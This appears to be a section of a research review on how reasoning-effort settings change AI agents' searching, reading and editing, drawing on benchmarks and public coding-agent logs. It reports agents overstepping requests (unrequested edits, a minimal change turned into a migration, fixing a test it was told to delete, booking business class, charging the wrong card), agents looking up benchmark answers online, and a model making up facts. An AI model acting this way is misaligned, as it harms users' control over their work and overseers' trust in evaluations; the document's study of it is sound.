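Some models do worse above medium effort. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), where agents work with large collections of company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1 at low, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored slightly lower at high than at medium. *Argo-Bench* tentatively suggests that the data returned by many tool calls buries the original objective in a long context. Web agents could have the same problem, because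 every page they open adds text to the prompt.

### Cost, delay and unwanted actions

Unlike an unrequested edit, which stays in the code where a reviewer can find and remove it, an unnecessary search leaves no trace in the answer. The user may notice only that the answer took longer or cost more.

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents have to find the right tools for a series of tasks, more reasoning led to fewer failed searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number of tokens at every effort level, but in the basic version it completed all of its five-task episodes at high effort, compared with 55 percent at low. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

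Wider searching can also turn up a benchmark's answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent came across the correct answer in a published dataset or paper, but they don't break these down by effort. In coding, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for existing answers online far more often at xhigh than at low effort. If browsing agents do the same, tests on the live web could overstate the benefit of higher effort. Chen and colleagues' fixed document collection reduces this risk.

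Unwanted actions on a site matter more than wasted searches because they can take effect immediately, and an agent that submits a form or pays for a ticket may not be able to undo it. Ordinary scores may not distinguish harmful actions from other failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

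Their logs from a simulated airline service desk include several such mistakes. At low effort, o4-mini booked business class for a customer who had asked for the cheapest economy flight. At high effort, GPT-5 charged the wrong payment method. These are selected examples from a harness that the researchers later excluded from their accuracy results because it had exposed some of the test cases to the agents. The examples show that serious mistakes can happen at both low and high effort, but not at which setting they are more common.

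None of these web studies reports, by effort level, how many distinct pages agents opened, how many independent sources they compared, how often they did something on a site that the user hadn't requested, or how long users waited. Kapoor and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions about speed because running hundreds of agents in parallel distorts the timings.

The number of sources would be especially useful to know. On AssistantBench, excluding runs where the agent declined to answer, agents that checked a key result against an independent second source succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those that didn't. Easier tasks may offer more sources to check, so the second source didn't necessarily cause the success. Readers can't tell from a search count whether an agent made this check, because twenty queries can all lead to the same page.

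## Evidence from everyday use of coding agents

Unlike benchmarks, everyday sessions involve real requests, real codebases, and users who object when an agent does something they didn't want. But these sessions are weak evidence about the effort setting, because people raise it for harder tasks, and companies often change models, harnesses and default levels at the same time. In the most detailed public logs around a change in the default effort level, most of the apparent effect began before the change.

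### What users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. A language model looked for moments when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent of them genuine.

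In 10.2 percent of the episodes, or about 8 per 100 sessions, the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative. Some agents treated a question as permission to edit code, and others added infrastructure nobody had asked for. The true share is probably higher, because a separate category for breaking an explicit limit (38.3 percent) also included some unrequested work. For example, one developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow.

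These developers knew what they wanted, which a comparison with a reference fix can only estimate. But the conversation contains no objection when a user undoes an edit without comment or never notices it. Some users also object more than others. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied 5,785 of the sessions, the most common type of user had a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output.

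The share of episodes involving overreach fell between February 2025 and April 2026. It isn't possible to tell from the logs whether effort levels contributed to the decline, because most logs don't record which model the developer used, and Tang and colleagues didn't compare effort levels.

### Effort follows difficulty

In *Using Opus 5 'Low' is better than expected*, a blogger describes running Claude Opus 5 at low effort and raising the level only for tasks such as a tricky bug or "a change spanning a lot of files". The blogger's high-effort sessions would therefore change more files even if the setting had no effect.

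Suppose such a user has 80 small tasks that each require changing one file and 20 large tasks that each require changing six. The user runs 76 small tasks and 4 large ones at low effort, and the other 4 small tasks and 16 large ones at high effort. The low-effort sessions change an average of 1.25 files and the high-effort sessions change an average of 5. The averages in the logs differ fourfold, even though the agent would have changed the same files at either level.

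Users also raise the effort when a session is already going badly, as Hallie advises. She recommends treating the level mainly as a general preference rather than choosing it for each task. If everyone did that, comparing effort levels would mean comparing people who do different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for users with more expertise in the subject. If experts also tend to choose higher effort levels, some of that extra work could be mistaken for an effect of the effort setting.

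Task difficulty can even make reading code look harmful. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, sorted the tool calls that six models made on SWE-bench Verified. The number of calls that read or analysed code was more strongly linked with failure than any other measure they compared. Its correlation with success was −0.200, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines edited. Both correlations are weak, and the first accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in success.

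A hard task can cause an agent both to read more and to fail. On tasks that human developers expected to take longer, the agents read, edited and tested more. The association between reading and failure therefore doesn't show that reading causes failure, or that higher effort is harmful because it leads agents to read more.

Balepur and colleagues also built artificial tasks whose difficulty they could control. In one set, they increased the number of irrelevant functions from 5 to 200 while keeping the number that needed editing the same. The agents put more work into reading and analysing the code, but their answers stayed almost perfect. If reading itself caused failure, their accuracy should have fallen.

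Accuracy did fall on a harder task, in which agents had to move the shared logic of two classes into a common parent and keep the differences separate. As the classes grew, the agents analysed much more code and succeeded less often. They preserved the program's behaviour in over 90 percent of cases, and most failures occurred because they missed the few lines that differed between the classes. These agents had understood too little of the code, so their failures don't suggest that they should have read less.

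### Changes of default as natural experiments

When a company changes the default effort level, it changes the level for everyone who never chose one, on easy and hard tasks alike. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare the same users' sessions before and after. It works only if nothing else changes at the same time, and in Claude Code something else usually did:

| Change in default | Date in 2026 | Other changes around that time |
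|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high to medium | March 4 | Claude Code began hiding the model's thinking from users |
| Opus 4.6, medium to high | April 7 | A bug was deleting earlier reasoning, from March 26 to April 10 |
| High for Opus 4.6, xhigh for Opus 4.7 | April 16 | New model, and word limits in the system prompt until April 20 |
| High for Opus 5, medium for Opus 5.5 | Launch of Opus 5.5 | New model |

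In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed at medium until the company restored the high default.

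The three weeks from March 4 to March 26 offer the cleanest comparison, because the model stayed the same and the bug hadn't appeared yet. The release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* limits the change to Max and Team subscribers, so users on other plans could serve as a comparison group if their default didn't change. Anthropic's account discusses intelligence and speed but gives no counts of files read or lines changed.

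The return to high effort is less useful as evidence because only six days passed between the end of the bug on April 10 and the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. The bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

With Opus 4.7, Anthropic automatically moved Claude Code users to xhigh effort if they had never set a level. But according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), this model also calls tools less often and starts fewer subagents than Opus 4.6. A user could therefore go from high to xhigh and see fewer tool calls. The word limits complicate the comparison further. Anthropic had instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and removed the limits after one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop.

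A lower default effort level may not mean less work, because levels don't match across models. Opus 4.8 defaults to high, one level below Opus 4.7's default in Claude Code, yet Anthropic says it uses a similar number of tokens on coding tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a change in default from high to medium, and the same could be true there. The new default therefore isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 reads or edits less than Opus 5.

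### Reads per edit in early 2026

One user's logs cover the March change. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, counted 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 Claude Code session files, mostly from work on a compiler project. (The user, Ben Vanik, had Claude produce the analysis.) The number of file reads per edit fell sharply:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
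|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 (default changed) | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |
| March 23 | 2.0 |
| March 30 | 1.6 |

Most of the fall came before March 4, so the new default can't have caused that part. The ratio averaged 3.0 in the two weeks before the change and about 2.0 in the two full weeks after it, a fall of about a third.

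Even this smaller fall is probably too large for effort alone to explain. In Badertdinov and Golubev's controlled sweep, Opus 4.8 made about 3.3 exploring and reading actions per file change at xhigh effort and 2.7 at low, a fall of less than a fifth across the whole range. Opus 4.6 may respond more strongly to effort, but the March change lowered its effort by only one level.

The user's work also changed. benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Some of these projects may have needed more new code and less reading. The early figures also rest on little data, with roughly 1,200 edits logged from January 30 to February 12, compared with about 15,000 from March 8 to 23.

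Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the results might have been affected by both the new default and adaptive thinking, which Opus 4.6 introduced on February 9 and which lets the model decide how long to think at each step. The timing of adaptive thinking fits the February fall better than that of the new default. Cherny later read five transcripts from another user who had complained, and found that every request had used high effort. The model had made up facts on steps where it did no reasoning, so he suspected adaptive thinking rather than the effort default.

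In the logs, the share of changes in which the agent rewrote a whole file also rose, from 4.9 to 10.0 percent, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Rewriting a whole file can widen the edit footprint, but it can also change only a few lines.

Most of the complaints in benvanik's analysis are that the agent did too little. A script that searched for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point" found them 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that no script was counting then. Stopping early and asking permission fit Anthropic's description of low effort, but these logs can't establish that the new default caused this behaviour.

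### One user's switch from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Christie (2026), in *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, compared the two models in one user's 518 Claude Code sessions from December 2025 to February 2026. Scripts divided the sessions into 2,837 tasks, 1,900 with Opus 4.5 and 937 with Opus 4.6. The last two rows of the table are Christie's totals divided by the number of tasks:

| Average per task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change |
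|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 8.9 | 12.9 | +44% |
| Files touched | 1.7 | 2.3 | +40% |
| Lines added or removed | 126 | 130 | +3% |

Opus 4.6 spent 2.3 times as long exploring before it started work, and it rewrote its own edits less often (11.6 percent of the time, down from 18.2). It made more tool calls and touched more files, but changed only slightly more code. A few very large tasks could distort these averages, but the results show that tool calls can increase without a similar increase in changed lines in everyday work too.

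Christie calls the findings anecdotal. The Opus 4.6 data cover only 13 days, and the user began giving the new model larger tasks and interrupting it less, which alone would increase the number of tool calls. Comparing tasks of equal complexity doesn't fully solve this problem, because Christie inferred complexity from the number of tool calls, files and changed lines. If Opus 4.6 makes more calls on the same task, that task can be classed as more complex.

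The study compares models, not effort levels, and its data end before the March change of default. It is mainly useful here for comparing the size of effects. Tool calls rose 44 percent with the switch of models, close to the rise of about 50 percent for Opus 4.8 between medium and xhigh effort. So when a new model arrives with a new default, researchers can't tell from everyday logs which of the two caused a change of this size.

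The two users' logs also show opposite trends. Christie's agent explored more after the move to Opus 4.6 in early February, while benvanik's agent made fewer reads per edit over the following weeks. Neither user's experience can safely be generalized to other users.

### Complaints about unrequested work

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can widen the scope of a task, but a user's complaint about this doesn't show that effort played a part unless the user also tried the same request at another effort level. *Using Opus 5 'Low' is better than expected*, a blog post by a user who switched from max to low, reports faster work, lower token use and interface designs of much the same quality, but doesn't mention whether the edits became narrower.

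Other users' reports also don't compare the same task at two effort levels. In the bcherny discussion, one user had asked Claude Code to delete a failing test and came back to find it repeatedly trying to fix the test instead. The agent clearly ignored the limits of the request, but the user didn't give the effort level. Another user hadn't noticed the new medium default until the quality of the work dropped, and now always uses max. A third felt that max makes the model "desperate" and leads it to take shortcuts.

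Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* comes closer to a controlled test. It compared Fable 5 at different effort levels over five rounds of experiments and found that the model solved the same problems with the same method at every level. At higher effort, the model spent the extra time rechecking its answer and adding caveats. One person ran these tests, and the article doesn't report edit footprints.

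The same article describes another possible cause of unrequested edits, which is that Claude Code gives different models different instructions. In the instructions captured for the article, Sonnet 5 still received rules such as "don't add abstractions" and "don't add error handling", while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 got a prompt about 70 percent shorter. A user who switches from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5 may therefore lose some of the rules against overreach without knowing it. If the agent then starts tidying nearby code, the user might blame the model or its effort level instead of the missing instructions.
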